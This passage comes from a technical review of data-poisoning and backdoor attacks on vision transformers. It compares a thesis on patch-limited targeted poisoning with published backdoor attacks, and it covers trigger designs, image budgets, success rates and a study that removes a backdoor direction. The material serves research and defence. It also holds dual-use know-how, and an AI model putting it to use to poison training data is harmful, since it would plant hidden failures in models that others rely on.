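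An appendix to the thesis weakens the pattern. On images enlarged to 96 pixels, Peery altered 27 of 36 patches, again three quarters, but the attack succeeded in only one run of three. He suspects this is because the clean model was more accurate, and a more accurate model may be harder to push away from the correct class. The clean model for 96-pixel images was right on 86% of the test set, almost ten percentage points more than the model for 32-pixel images. Enlarging the images changed both the number of patches and the quality of the model, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the drop came from each. Three quarters is also not a fixed threshold, because altering half the patches was enough when Peery no longer chose the frog images at random.

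### What the choice of images adds

With a budget of 500 images and eight patches in each, the attack failed in all three runs when the frog images were chosen at random. It succeeded in all three when the attacker chose them by gradient size, and in two of three with GAS. Peery ran the same comparison for three more targets: a car to be classified as a cat, an airplane as a bird, and a frog as a dog. All the runs below used 1% of the images, eight of 16 patches and ε = 32.

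| Target and attacker's class | Random images, rollout patches | Gradient-size images, rollout patches | Gradient-size images, gradient-size patches | GAS images, rollout patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as frog | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Car as cat | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Airplane as bird | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Frog as dog | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

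Randomly chosen images succeeded in five of 12 runs, while each deliberate selection method succeeded in 11 or 12. Peery found a similar gap with 12 patches and the stricter limit ε = 16, where random images succeeded in six of 12 runs and the other methods in 10 to 12. This gap is the most consistent result in the thesis. For the dog, choosing better frog images helped more than doubling the number of random ones, without a larger budget.

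The choice of patches seems to matter much less. Over all the settings Peery tried with images chosen by gradient size, attacks with rollout patches and attacks with gradient-size patches each succeeded in 34 of 36 runs. Rollout gave a lower attacker's loss in five of the eight comparisons where the losses differed, close to an even split. With random images, choosing patches by gradient size did slightly better than rollout.

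Peery nevertheless states in the thesis's abstract that rollout helps to compensate for a patch limit. Supporting that claim would require comparing rollout with randomly chosen patches, which Peery lists among the attacker's options but reports no results for. Rollout might be useful, or any eight patches might do nearly as well. If rollout is a poor way to choose patches, the patch-limited attacks were weaker than they had to be, and the thesis's comparison of images and patches overstates how much an attack loses from the patch limit.

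### Fifty images with every patch open

A later experiment best supports Peery's conclusion. He targeted the dog, cut the image budget to 0.1% (50 frog images), kept ε at 32 and removed the patch limit. When the attacker used GAS to choose the frog images, the attack succeeded in all three runs.

Peery does not give the image size for this experiment. Fifty images contain 200 patches if the images are 32 pixels a side, 800 if they are 64 and 1,800 if they are 96. Even 1,800 is less than half the 4,000 patches altered when the attacker spread the noise over 500 images. An attacker who knows which frogs to use can therefore succeed with far fewer altered patches by concentrating the noise in a few of them.

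However, the result depends heavily on GAS. The next table compares the 50-image attacks with the earlier 500-image attacks, with the attacker's average loss in brackets. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 82% for "frog", and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

| How the attacker chose the images | 50 images, all patches | 500 images, 8 of 16 patches (by rollout) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 3 (8.652) | 0 of 3 (6.201) |
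| Gradient size | 0 of 3 (3.047) | 3 of 3 (0.015) |
| GAS | 3 of 3 (0.197) | 2 of 3 (0.594) |

Under GAS, the attack on a few complete images did slightly better than the attack on many half-covered ones, but under gradient size it did much worse. The cuts are unequal in both rows, since the left column has a tenth of the images and the right column has half of the patches. With a tenth of the images, the attack still worked under GAS but not under gradient size, where it did still work with half of the patches. If the 50-image runs used 32-pixel images, the columns also differ in model accuracy, and the less accurate model may have been easier to fool.

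Work on CNNs helps fill the gap between 50 and 500 images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on ResNet-18 with different image budgets, allowing changes anywhere in the image. Their targets were all dogs. For dogs that clean models had consistently classified correctly during training, the success rate fell from 96% with a 1% budget to 74% with 0.5% and 26% with 0.1%. For dogs that clean models had often misclassified, the rates at the same budgets were 99%, 96% and 66%.

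Halving the number of images therefore lowered the attack's success rate on a CNN by between 3 and 22 percentage points. In Peery's experiments, a smaller cut, from three quarters of the patches to half, took the attack from frequent success to no successes in eight runs. Although this comparison crosses two architectures and two training recipes, and Peery's single dog may have been unusually sensitive, it is consistent with his conclusion.

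There is also a plausible mechanism, though nobody has tested it. Removing some of the poisoned images shortens g_S, because fewer gradients add up, but the attacker can still turn each remaining gradient just as far towards the target. A patch limit restricts how far each gradient can turn. Geiping and colleagues point out that if the noise had no limit, the best poisoned image would be a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at every stage of training. Loosening the limit within each image brings the attacker closer to that case, while adding more images under the same limit does not.

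One of Peery's observations fits this explanation badly. Of the two attacks he compared, the one with the lower final B, and so the better alignment, had the lower success rate. The attacks had different targets and limits, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that alignment at a single set of weights imperfectly predicts what happens in training.

### Limits on pixel values

An attacker also faces a limit on pixel changes, ε. Peery says this limit may be harder to overcome than the limit on patches, but he calls the evidence inconclusive.

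His results support the caution. Starting from 12 patches and ε = 32, he tightened one limit at a time, for four targets and four combinations of selection rules. The attack succeeded in 39 of 48 runs when he reduced the patches to eight, and in the same number when he instead reduced ε to 16. The two cuts led to different losses in 12 comparisons, and the patch cut hurt the attack more in six of them and the ε cut in the other six. Under GAS, the patch cut hurt the attack more for all three targets that showed a difference, which is the opposite of what Peery's remark suggests.

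One cut removed a third of the patches, and the other halved the permitted change, ε. Measured by proportion, the patch limit was stricter. But an attacker may care more about what a human inspector notices than about proportions, and by that standard there is no natural way to equate a third of the patches with half of ε. The same problem affects the comparison between patches and images. "Patch limits hurt more" can mean more per patch removed, more per percentage cut, or more relative to the amount of access the attacker gives up. Peery's table covers only the first two.

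*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used gradient matching on CNNs without a patch limit and found that ε influenced success more than the number of poisoned images did. The attack still worked fairly well with 0.2% of the training set poisoned, but only when ε was at least 8. This agrees with the idea that freedom within each image matters more than the number of images, although ε and k restrict that freedom in different ways.

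### How much three runs can show

In Peery's main table, the attack succeeded in none of three runs with 500 images and in two of three with 1,000. This difference could easily be chance. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, and even one with a true success rate of 63% will do so about 5% of the time.

The runs are also less independent than they seem. Peery usually computed one set of poisoned images and trained the victim on it three times. The three results show how much success varies with the victim's training, but not with the attacker's random starting noise or the choice of frogs. All the attacks at a given image size also relied on the same clean model. Geiping and colleagues tested each setting on ten targets, with eight victim models for each. Even with 80 runs, the standard error was as high as 12 percentage points in one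 setting, because success varied so much between targets.

Xu and colleagues measured this variation on a larger scale. They tried to get 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight runs for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in every run for 58.67% of the combinations and in less than 40% of runs for 17.44%. Testing only one combination could therefore make the same attack look either reliable or weak.

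Peery's four targets differ just as widely. The attack meant to make a frog pass as a dog succeeded in all 36 runs, under every limit and every selection rule, so it can't show which limit is harsher, though it makes up about a quarter of the data on the four targets. The attack meant to make a dog pass as a frog had the highest loss of the four in every setting with random images. Peery suspected at first that attacks are harder when the two classes look alike, but these results contradict that, because the two attacks involve the same pair of classes and differ greatly in difficulty.

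Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that attacks succeed more often on images that clean models tend to misclassify. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly throughout training. Later attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on airplanes that the clean models almost always got right, compared with 93.83% on those they got wrong most often. The measure was less informative for ordinary images. Among 200 airplanes picked at random, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, and on a dataset with 200 classes it did not predict success consistently.

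They also removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and class because the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted. Peery describes no such check for his four targets. His clean models misclassified roughly a seventh to a quarter of the test images, depending on image size, so some targets would need little or no poison. The failures with the dog make this unlikely for the main comparison, but it remains possible for the frog that was always classified as a dog.

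The thesis is undergraduate work that a university committee approved but no journal or conference reviewed. Its main experiments cover one small model and one small dataset. Peery limited patches mainly to speed up computation, but his own program did not run faster.

### Later attacks on more realistic targets

A brief search of preprints found no replication of the thesis and no later clean-label targeted attack with a patch limit. The closest work on vision transformers, MEGATRON by Gong and colleagues, is a backdoor attack.

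Chen and colleagues later tested whether gradient matching could make a model misclassify a physical object and not only one fixed photograph, which is what an intruder at a door camera would need. They used photographs of cars taken from all sides. When the attacker worked from a single view, Witches' Brew succeeded mostly on similar views and rarely on others. The researchers then gave the attacker ten views of each car and tested the poisoned models on the remaining photographs.

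Chen and colleagues also changed the objective. B compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths. Correctly labelled frogs usually produce short gradients, because the model already classifies them well, and a short gradient may be too weak to outweigh the clean data even if it points the right way. They therefore multiplied B by the squared distance between the two gradients, so that the attacker had to match length as well. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and ε = 16, this raised the success rate on ResNet-18 from 82.40% to 90.13%, and on a small CNN from 30.38% to 76.48%. Peery used the original objective throughout. An attacker with few images has the most to gain from longer gradients, so the revised objective could change how much an attack loses from fewer images relative to fewer patches.

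Some of these poisoned images also worked on models with attention layers. The attacker computed the noise on VGG11, a CNN, without knowing which model the victim would train. On LeViT-384, a vision transformer that borrows features from CNNs, the original objective succeeded 51.34% of the time and the revised one 61.09%. On Swin V2, a larger vision transformer, the success rate was 41.03%. In these tests the attacker could alter every patch. It is unknown how many of the attacks would still succeed if the noise had to fit into half of each image.

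## How many images and patches does a backdoor need?

A backdoor can work with a trigger that fills a single patch, whereas Peery's targeted attack on the dog photograph failed with noise in half the patches of 500 randomly chosen images. A targeted attack has to cause the error through the training images alone, while a backdoor attacker also puts the trigger into the test image, so the model only has to learn to respond to that trigger.

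A backdoor therefore has two patch limits, one for each poisoned training image and one for the test image. The test-image limit is easy to meet for an attacker who uploads a file, but much harder for one who walks past a camera. The studies below all used digitally inserted triggers, so their success rates don't account for lighting, distance or viewing angle.

### Attackers who only supply images

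BadNets (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the oldest and simplest of these attacks. It is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker pastes a small trigger pattern onto some training images and relabels them as the class the trigger should produce.

The hidden-trigger attack, which Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash introduced in 2020, is clean-label and keeps the trigger pattern out of the training set. The attacker adds faint noise to images of the target class so that the network's internal features for them resemble its features for images of a different class with the trigger pasted on. The noise can cover every patch of a training image.

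Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), tested BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack on ViT-Base, a medium-sized vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. They made 600 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the dataset, for each of ten random pairs of classes, such as mountain bikes to be misclassified as iPods. With the trigger present, the model assigned 69.60% of the source-class images to the attacker's class under BadNets and 61.40% under the hidden-trigger attack. Its accuracy on clean images changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Across transformers, the hidden-trigger result ranged from 56.20% on the smaller ViT-Small to 81.60% on CaiT, a deeper design.

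The 0.05% figure understates how heavily the attacker poisons the target class. All 600 poisoned images carry that class's label, and ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so the attacker adds nearly half as many images as the class already has. The victim also trained only the last layer. This helps the hidden-trigger attack because, if the attacker computed the noise on the same public model, the features it imitates don't change during training, as they would if the victim fine-tuned the whole network.

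The trigger in the hidden-trigger attack is 30 by 30 pixels, or 1.8% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Its area equals about three and a half patches, but it touches between four and nine, depending on its position on the grid. An earlier version of the work, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), puts the usual size of backdoor triggers at 2–5% of the image. Its triggers are random squares not fitted to any particular model.

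MEGATRON, the clean-label attack by Gong and colleagues, builds on the hidden-trigger idea but computes a better trigger. The attacker uses their own vision transformer to find a pattern that makes an image's last-layer attention resemble the target class's and draws attention to the area around the trigger. They then turn the pattern into eight overlapping versions, each with one part more visible than the rest, and any of the eight can activate the backdoor.

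On four datasets, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time with an optimised trigger, compared with 42% to 52% with a random one. When the victim trained a ViT-Small or a CaiT instead of the default DeiT, success fell to between 79% and 92%. When Gong and colleagues moved the trigger slightly at test time, the attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time within an area of six patches, which they describe as much larger than the trigger.

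They varied the image budget too:

| Share of training images poisoned | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77.93% | 77.96% | 88.90% | 79.98% |
| 6% | 89.97% | 87.00% | 96.18% | 95.36% |
| 10% | 94.46% | 95.98% | 97.01% | 96.57% |

These budgets are very large for a clean-label attack. Gong and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of all training images, and every poisoned image belongs to the target class. In CIFAR-10, 10% is 5,000 images, as many as the whole target class contains. In CIFAR-100, even 2% is 1,000 images, but the class has only 500. If the definition is right, the attacker must add new images or many altered copies of existing ones, which would make the target class conspicuously larger than the others.

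### Attackers who know the weights

*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes BadViT, an attack in which the attacker has more information. The attacker knows the pretrained model's architecture and weights and has part of its training data. The attacker can alter images and labels but can't change how the victim trains. The attacker uses this knowledge to compute a one-patch pattern that draws as much of the model's attention as possible in every layer. In its basic form, the trigger is a visible 16-by-16-pixel mosaic that fills the upper left patch of the image's 196.

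Yuan and colleagues compared this trigger with a plain white square of the same size in the same place. They fine-tuned DeiT-T, the model Peery attacked, for one pass through ImageNet:

| Share of images poisoned | BadViT trigger | White square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.00% | 96.29% |
| 4% | 100.00% | 95.64% |
| 2% | 100.00% | 94.19% |
| 1% | 100.00% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 95.25% | 0.02% |

The white square stopped working altogether as the share of poisoned images fell from 2% to 1%, or from about 26,000 images to 13,000. The optimised trigger still worked with about 2,600. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore succeed with far fewer poisoned images, without a larger trigger.

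A fainter version of BadViT blends the pattern into the patch. With 10% of the images poisoned and the pattern limited to changes of 4/255 on normalised pixel values, the attack succeeded 98.05% of the time. A model trained on this pattern also responded 99.70% of the time to a stronger one, limited to 64/255, at test time, but a model trained on the stronger pattern almost never responded to the fainter one. An attacker can therefore use a faint trigger in the training set, where someone may look for it, and a more visible one later.

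Yuan and colleagues also ran a clean-label version, which is the closest available comparison to Peery's targeted attack. They added the trigger only to images already in the target class, then fine-tuned DeiT-T on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 95.71% of the time. The rate must refer to the target class, not the whole dataset, because the experiments go up to 100% without changing any labels. At 100%, accuracy on clean images fell to 84.44%, about what one would expect if the model could no longer recognise one of the ten classes.

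On this reading, the attacker poisoned 500 images of one class, which matches Peery's main budget, and used the same model and dataset. One patch per image was enough, whereas Peery's attack usually needed three quarters of the patches when the images were chosen at random. The comparison is loose because BadViT's attacker also altered the test image and could fill the patch with any colours, while Peery's attacker had to keep changes within ε = 32.

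### Attackers who control training or memory

The next two attacks assume an attacker who trains a model and then publishes it for others to download. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) introduces AIBA, which is designed to avoid a weakness of BadViT, whose trigger shows up as a bright spot on a map of the model's attention. AIBA uses attention rollout to find the 24 patches in each image that already influence the class token most and adds a faint pattern to them, so the positions differ between images. The attacker alternates between adjusting the pattern and adjusting the model's weights, so that each adapts to the other.

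With 10% of ImageNet poisoned and pixel changes of at most 4, AIBA succeeded 99.97% of the time on DeiT-Base, a larger DeiT model. The number of patches barely affected the success rate, which was 99.76% with four patches and 99.98% with 32. Adding patches also increased the difference between the attention maps of clean and triggered images, which made the trigger slightly easier to notice by that measure. Wang and colleagues chose 24 patches as a compromise.

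PASTA, by Liu and colleagues, also needs full control of training. The attacker poisons 1% of the images for ImageNet and 2% for smaller datasets, adding a faint trigger to one patch in each poisoned image. As in AIBA, the trigger pattern and the model adapt to each other during training. At test time, the attacker can insert the trigger into more patches than were used in training, and Liu and colleagues used ten or twenty to get past some defences.

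In TrojViT, by Zheng, Lou and Jiang, the attacker computes a trigger and then flips selected bits of the model's weights in the computer's memory. This changes no training images, so it is not data poisoning, though papers on backdoors in vision transformers often list it beside data poisoning attacks. TrojViT succeeded 98.98% of the time on DeiT-Base in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, but that figure doesn't show how many poisoned images a backdoor needs.

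### A trigger that works in other patches

Liu and colleagues also measured something that matters for any attacker who can't choose exactly where the trigger will appear. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet with a random pattern in one patch, then moved the pattern through all P = 196 patches of the test images and averaged the results:

TRE = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASR_P) / P

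Here ASR_i is the attack success rate when the trigger is in patch i. TRE stands for "trigger radiating effect", the paper's name for the finding that a trigger learned in one patch also works in neighbouring patches.

The table gives this average for several ways of training. "Strength" is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Trigger during training | Average success over all positions |
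|---|---|
| Replaces the centre patch | 99.30% |
| Added to the centre patch, strength 0.5 | 67.01% |
| Added to the centre patch, strength 1 | 79.76% |
| Added to the centre patch, strength 4 | 98.89% |
| Added to one of two opposite corners, strength 1 | 68.82% |

Corners behaved differently from other positions. A trigger learned in the centre worked poorly in all four corners, and a faint trigger learned in the top left corner worked well only in its own row and column. Alternating the trigger between two positions away from the corners raised the average to roughly 90% with a pattern of strength 1, although each poisoned image still had only one altered patch. An attacker can therefore cover more test positions without altering more images or more patches per image. Carlini and Terzis found a related benefit from varying the trigger's position when attacking a CNN, but only with enough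 poisoned images.

These first experiments used fixed patterns and fine-tuning, so the effect does not seem to depend on the elaborate training that PASTA adds. PASTA trains with nine positions: the centre, the middle of each quarter and the four corners. It succeeded 99.13% of the time, averaged over all positions and four datasets. The lowest figure was 97.70%, on ImageNet, where accuracy on clean images also fell from 77.34% to 73.38%, a loss of about four points that a careful user might notice.

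Liu and colleagues contrast the 99.13% with an average of 45.42% for three earlier attacks, but that average combines very different results. BadViT's visible trigger worked across as wide a range of positions as PASTA's, succeeding 99.83% of the time on ImageNet and slightly more often on other datasets. BadNets, with a trigger the size of one patch, succeeded 99.93% of the time on ImageNet in its trained position but only 1.17% on average over all positions. DBIA, whose trigger covers nine patches, reached 100% in its trained position and 2.33% on average.

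The strength of the trigger can't fully explain these differences. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the BadNets and BadViT triggers changed the images by almost the same amount (42.15 and 42.05), yet their averages were 14.27% and 100%. The spread must also depend on the pattern, the position in training or the way the model was fine-tuned. PASTA improves on BadViT mainly by achieving the spread with a trigger people can hardly see. On ImageNet, the strength of PASTA's trigger was 2.3, compared with 208.6 for BadViT's.

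The result is weaker evidence for a sticker on a real object, because Liu and colleagues moved the trigger in steps of 16 pixels, so it always lined up with the patch grid. A sticker photographed by a camera would rarely line up that way. Yuan and colleagues found that a white square succeeded 96.29% of the time on DeiT-T when it filled one patch and 91.07% when it straddled four, but they kept it in the same position in training and testing. Neither experiment shows what happens when a trigger is aligned with the grid in training but appears out of alignment, or at a different size, in testing.

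### Trading images against trigger area

The table below lists the main results. The hidden-trigger attack and MEGATRON have two patch figures because their training images contain faint noise rather than a visible trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Model and dataset | Images poisoned | Patches affected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Images and labels | ViT-Base, ImageNet | 0.05% | Small visible square | 69.60% |
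| Hidden trigger | Images | ViT-Base, ImageNet | 0.05% | Up to all 196 in training, 4 to 9 in the test image | 61.40% |
| MEGATRON | Images | DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 2% to 10% | Up to all 196 in training, fewer than 6 in the test image | 77.93% to 94.46% |
| BadViT, visible | Images and labels, with knowledge of the weights | DeiT-T, ImageNet | 0.2% to 10% | 1 of 196 | 95.25% to 100% |
| AIBA | Whole training process | DeiT-Base, ImageNet | 10% | 24 of 196 | 99.97% |
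| PASTA | Whole training process | ViT-Base, ImageNet | 1% | 1 of 196 | 97.70%, averaged over all positions |
| TrojViT | Weights in memory | DeiT-Base, ImageNet | None | Visible, patch-based trigger | 98.98% |

A larger trigger helped the attacker very little in these experiments. AIBA's success rate rose by about a fifth of a percentage point when its trigger grew from four patches to 32. Yuan and colleagues shrank BadViT's trigger to 4 by 4 pixels, a sixteenth of a patch, and the attack still succeeded 99.87% of the time. Enlarging a plain white square from 16 to 32 pixels per side raised the success rate on DeiT-T from 96.29% to 97.52%.

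A faint trigger spread over the whole image can work less well than a small patch. Yuan and colleagues blended a cartoon picture into all 196 patches. At 2% opacity in training, the attack succeeded 21.21% of the time on DeiT-T. At 4% it succeeded 91.48% of the time, still less often than with a single white patch. Subramanya and colleagues tested WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the entire picture. With 600 poisoned images, it succeeded 41.80% of the time on ViT-Base, well below BadNets, which uses a small square. The trigger's appearance and how strongly it changes each patch seem to matter more than the area it covers.

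All the tests of trigger size used about 128,000 poisoned images, or 10% of ImageNet. With that many, the success rate was already close to 100%, so a larger trigger could barely raise it. A second or third patch might help considerably when the attacker has only a few hundred images. None of these studies varied the number of images and the trigger area together, so they don't show how far a larger trigger could make up for fewer images.

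Comparing the table's rows doesn't give that rate either. Subramanya and colleagues got BadNets to work most of the time with 600 images. Yuan and colleagues used a white square, which is essentially the same attack, and it failed completely with about 13,000 images. Liu and colleagues, apparently using the same 1% of ImageNet, got BadNets to succeed 99.93% of the time.

Differences in training could explain much of this. Yuan and colleagues made one pass through the data with a very low learning rate. Subramanya and colleagues made ten passes, with a learning rate a hundred times higher, and trained only the last layer. They also poisoned and tested one source class at a time, which is easier than getting the model to classify images of every class as bullfrogs, as BadViT does. Liu and colleagues trained their own attack for 20 rounds. The point at which the white square failed therefore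 probably reflects one short fine-tuning run, not a minimum for vision transformers in general.

The attacks also become more successful as the attacker's control expands from images alone to the whole training process. PASTA uses one patch and poisons 1% of images, compared with MEGATRON's 10%, but PASTA's attacker writes the final weights and so has no practical reason to limit the number of poisoned images. A user who downloads the model never sees those images.

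## What does the division into patches change, compared with a CNN?

A single patch altered specifically to mislead the model can fool a vision transformer more easily than a CNN of similar size. Most of this weakness seems to come from self-attention rather than from dividing the image into patches. Whether this weakness also makes transformers easier to poison depends on the attack and the trigger.

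In a CNN with 3 × 3 filters, a changed pixel affects a square 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 2L + 1 after L. Most CNNs also shrink the image between layers, which speeds up the spread, but the change still needs several layers to reach the far side of the image.

A transformer has no such delay, because attention connects all patches from the first layer. A changed patch can also reduce the influence of the other patches. For token i, each attention head computes

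z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where v_j is the value vector of token j and α_ij is its attention weight. The weights depend on the keys, so an attacker who alters patch k changes both v_k and the weights. If the new key matches many queries, α_ik rises and the other patches lose weight. When α_ik is close to 1, z_i contains almost nothing except the attacker's patch. A CNN's filters, by contrast, have the same weights for every image.

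### Damaged patches and adversarial patches

Early studies added noise to whole images and found that vision transformers withstood it better than CNNs. *Patch-Fool* (2022) attacked single patches instead and found that transformers are not always more robust than CNNs.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made the most careful comparison, in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained DeiT models and ResNets (a common family of CNNs) on ImageNet with the same recipe, in pairs of similar size and accuracy. To imitate natural damage, they applied 15 kinds of corruption at full strength to random patches. For the attack, they replaced patches with noise and adjusted the noise over 10,000 steps to cause an error, without limiting how much the pixels could change. The table shows how often each model misclassified images that both models in the pair had originally classified correctly.

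| Patches altered (of 196) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural damage | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural damage | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, natural damage | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

Attention can explain both halves of the table. In the attention rollout maps, DeiT gave little weight to naturally damaged patches and more to adversarial ones. Gu and colleagues describe the attacked patch's weight as close to 1, but their measurements suggest a milder effect. The attacked patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient with respect to the pixels in DeiT-S, about four times its share of the image's area, and 0.42% in ResNet-50. Gradients and attention weights are different quantities, but these figures are consistent with the patch receiving extra attention, though not all of it.

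Other designs help separate the effect of attention from that of the patches. MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches but has no self-attention, and a single adversarial patch fooled it 31.36% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows that shift between layers, was as robust as the CNNs. When Gu and colleagues spread DeiT's attention weights more evenly, the model became harder to fool.

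A patch attack on ResNet worked best near the centre of the image, even when the main object was in a corner, while DeiT was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed. This may be one reason Peery's two ways of choosing patches gave such similar results, although he studied poisoning and not attacks on trained models.

Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, tested more than 20 published models and got less uniform results. They altered the K patches where the loss had the steepest gradient, again with no limit on the pixel changes. With one patch altered, a standard ViT classified 59.46% of images correctly, compared with 38.33% for ResNet-50 and 64.47% for ConvNeXt V2-Base, a newer CNN. When more patches were altered, the CNNs generally did better than the standard transformers, whose accuracy had already dropped sharply at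 four patches.

These models were trained with different recipes, so their ranking is weaker evidence about architecture than the matched pairs are. Training details can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Gu and colleagues found that one adversarial patch fooled a ResNet-18 with one normalisation technique 51.3% of the time, and 71.1% of the time when they added a second technique.

Joshi and colleagues also compared altering one patch of 256 pixels with altering 256 pixels scattered over the image. The scattered changes did more damage to both models, leaving ViT with 25.44% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 9.03%. Confining the same number of altered pixels to one patch therefore weakens an attack on a trained model.

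### Why a weakness to patches may not help a poisoner

An attacker who adds a small change δ to the input of a finished model changes its loss by about

⟨∇_x L, δ⟩

A clean-label poisoner needs δ to change the direction in which training moves the weights. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the weight gradient ∇_θ L with respect to the pixels, the change in that gradient is about Jδ. Only the part that points along the target's gradient, g_T, helps the attacker, so the useful effect is about

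⟨g_T, Jδ⟩

A patch can have a large effect on the loss and a small effect on this second quantity, or the reverse. The experiments on trained models measured only the effect on predictions.

The target image in such an attack also contains no altered patch that could attract attention when the model classifies it, so the poison has to act through the weights and keep working while training changes them. Gu and colleagues found that their adversarial patches hardly transferred to other images or other models, so even a very effective patch might do little in a training set.

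Backdoors resemble attacks on finished models more closely, because the attacker puts the trigger into the test image. Yuan and colleagues designed the BadViT trigger to attract the model's attention, and it needed far fewer poisoned images than a white square did. An attacker can therefore use the transformer's sensitivity to patches for poisoning, at least if they control the test image and know the weights.

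### A backdoor as a direction inside the network

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026) examines what poisoning changes inside a model. Karayalçin and colleagues used ready-made poisoned models from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. All were ViT-Base models with 16-pixel patches and 12 layers. The attacks were all dirty-label and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images.

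For each model, they ran pairs of images through the network, one clean (x) and one with the trigger added (x_t). They recorded the activations at layer l, written x^l and x_t^l, and averaged the difference over all N pairs:

r^l = (1/N) Σ (x_t^l − x^l)

The average cancels out much of the variation between images and leaves the change that the trigger causes. One version uses the class token alone, and the other uses all tokens together.

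Adding this direction to the activations of clean images tests whether it causes the wrong predictions. With the all-token version, the model assigned 93.7% of these images to the attacker's class, and with the class-token version, 67.6%. Subtracting the direction from the activations of images with the trigger restored the correct class in 53.8% of cases with the all-token version and 21.3% with the class-token version.

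They then removed the direction from the model permanently. For this they used the layer where adding and subtracting the direction gained most in effect over the layer before. With r̂ as that layer's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that adds information to the tokens with

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Multiplying both sides by r̂ᵀ gives r̂ᵀW_new = 0, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along r̂. They changed the initial patch embedding and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block. The table shows averages for the 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

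| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Most of the remaining success comes from one attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. In one model with this backdoor, the success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. For every other attack, the rate fell below 5%.

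The small drop in overall clean accuracy may mask a much larger loss on one class. In a CIFAR-100 model with a trigger called TrojanNN, recall fell from 90% to zero after the repair, apparently for the attacker's target class. If so, the edited model no longer recognised that class, and overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points because the class is one of a hundred. The repair would be unacceptable to a user who needs that class.

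The method also requires the trigger to make the pairs of images, so Karayalçin and colleagues don't offer it as a practical defence. The experiment shows that a single direction controls most of these backdoors, but a defender would still have to find that direction. The experiment doesn't include CNNs, so it can't show whether a backdoor in a transformer is simpler than one in a CNN.

### Patch triggers and distributed triggers

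The layer at which the class token picks up the trigger depends on the trigger's form. With a fixed pattern such as BadNets, adding the all-token direction activated the backdoor from the earliest layers, but adding the class-token direction had little effect until much later layers. Karayalçin and colleagues infer that in the early layers, information about the trigger is still only in the patches it covers.

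The class token picked up faint distributed triggers in earlier layers. These triggers included WaNet, which warps the picture, and SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each image. This is plausibly because each patch contains enough of the disturbance for the network to detect it without combining information from several places. For SSBA, the change came around layer 5 or 6, whatever the dataset or poisoning rate. DeiT-S and Swin-S showed a similar contrast between BadNets and WaNet.

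The area a trigger covers does not fully explain this contrast. The Hello Kitty picture covers the whole image but behaved more like a patch trigger. Each patch contains a different part of the picture, so the network has to learn a different feature for each position.

Distributed triggers were also easier to imitate than patch triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues added noise of at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale to clean images, aiming to make the model choose any wrong class. A CIFAR-100 model with a backdoor called BPP, which slightly coarsens an image's colours, assigned 1,327 of 3,200 images to the attacker's class. The count was 243 for BadNets and 22 for TrojanNN, which both use patch triggers. For BPP, the changes inside the network closely matched the backdoor direction from the middle layers onwards. Apparently, faint noise can reproduce the effect of a faint trigger but not of a conspicuous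 patch.

The study's only test that does not need the trigger had a similar limitation. It compares the final layer's weights for each class with the weights of the early layers and flags any class with an unusually strong match. The test easily detected WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

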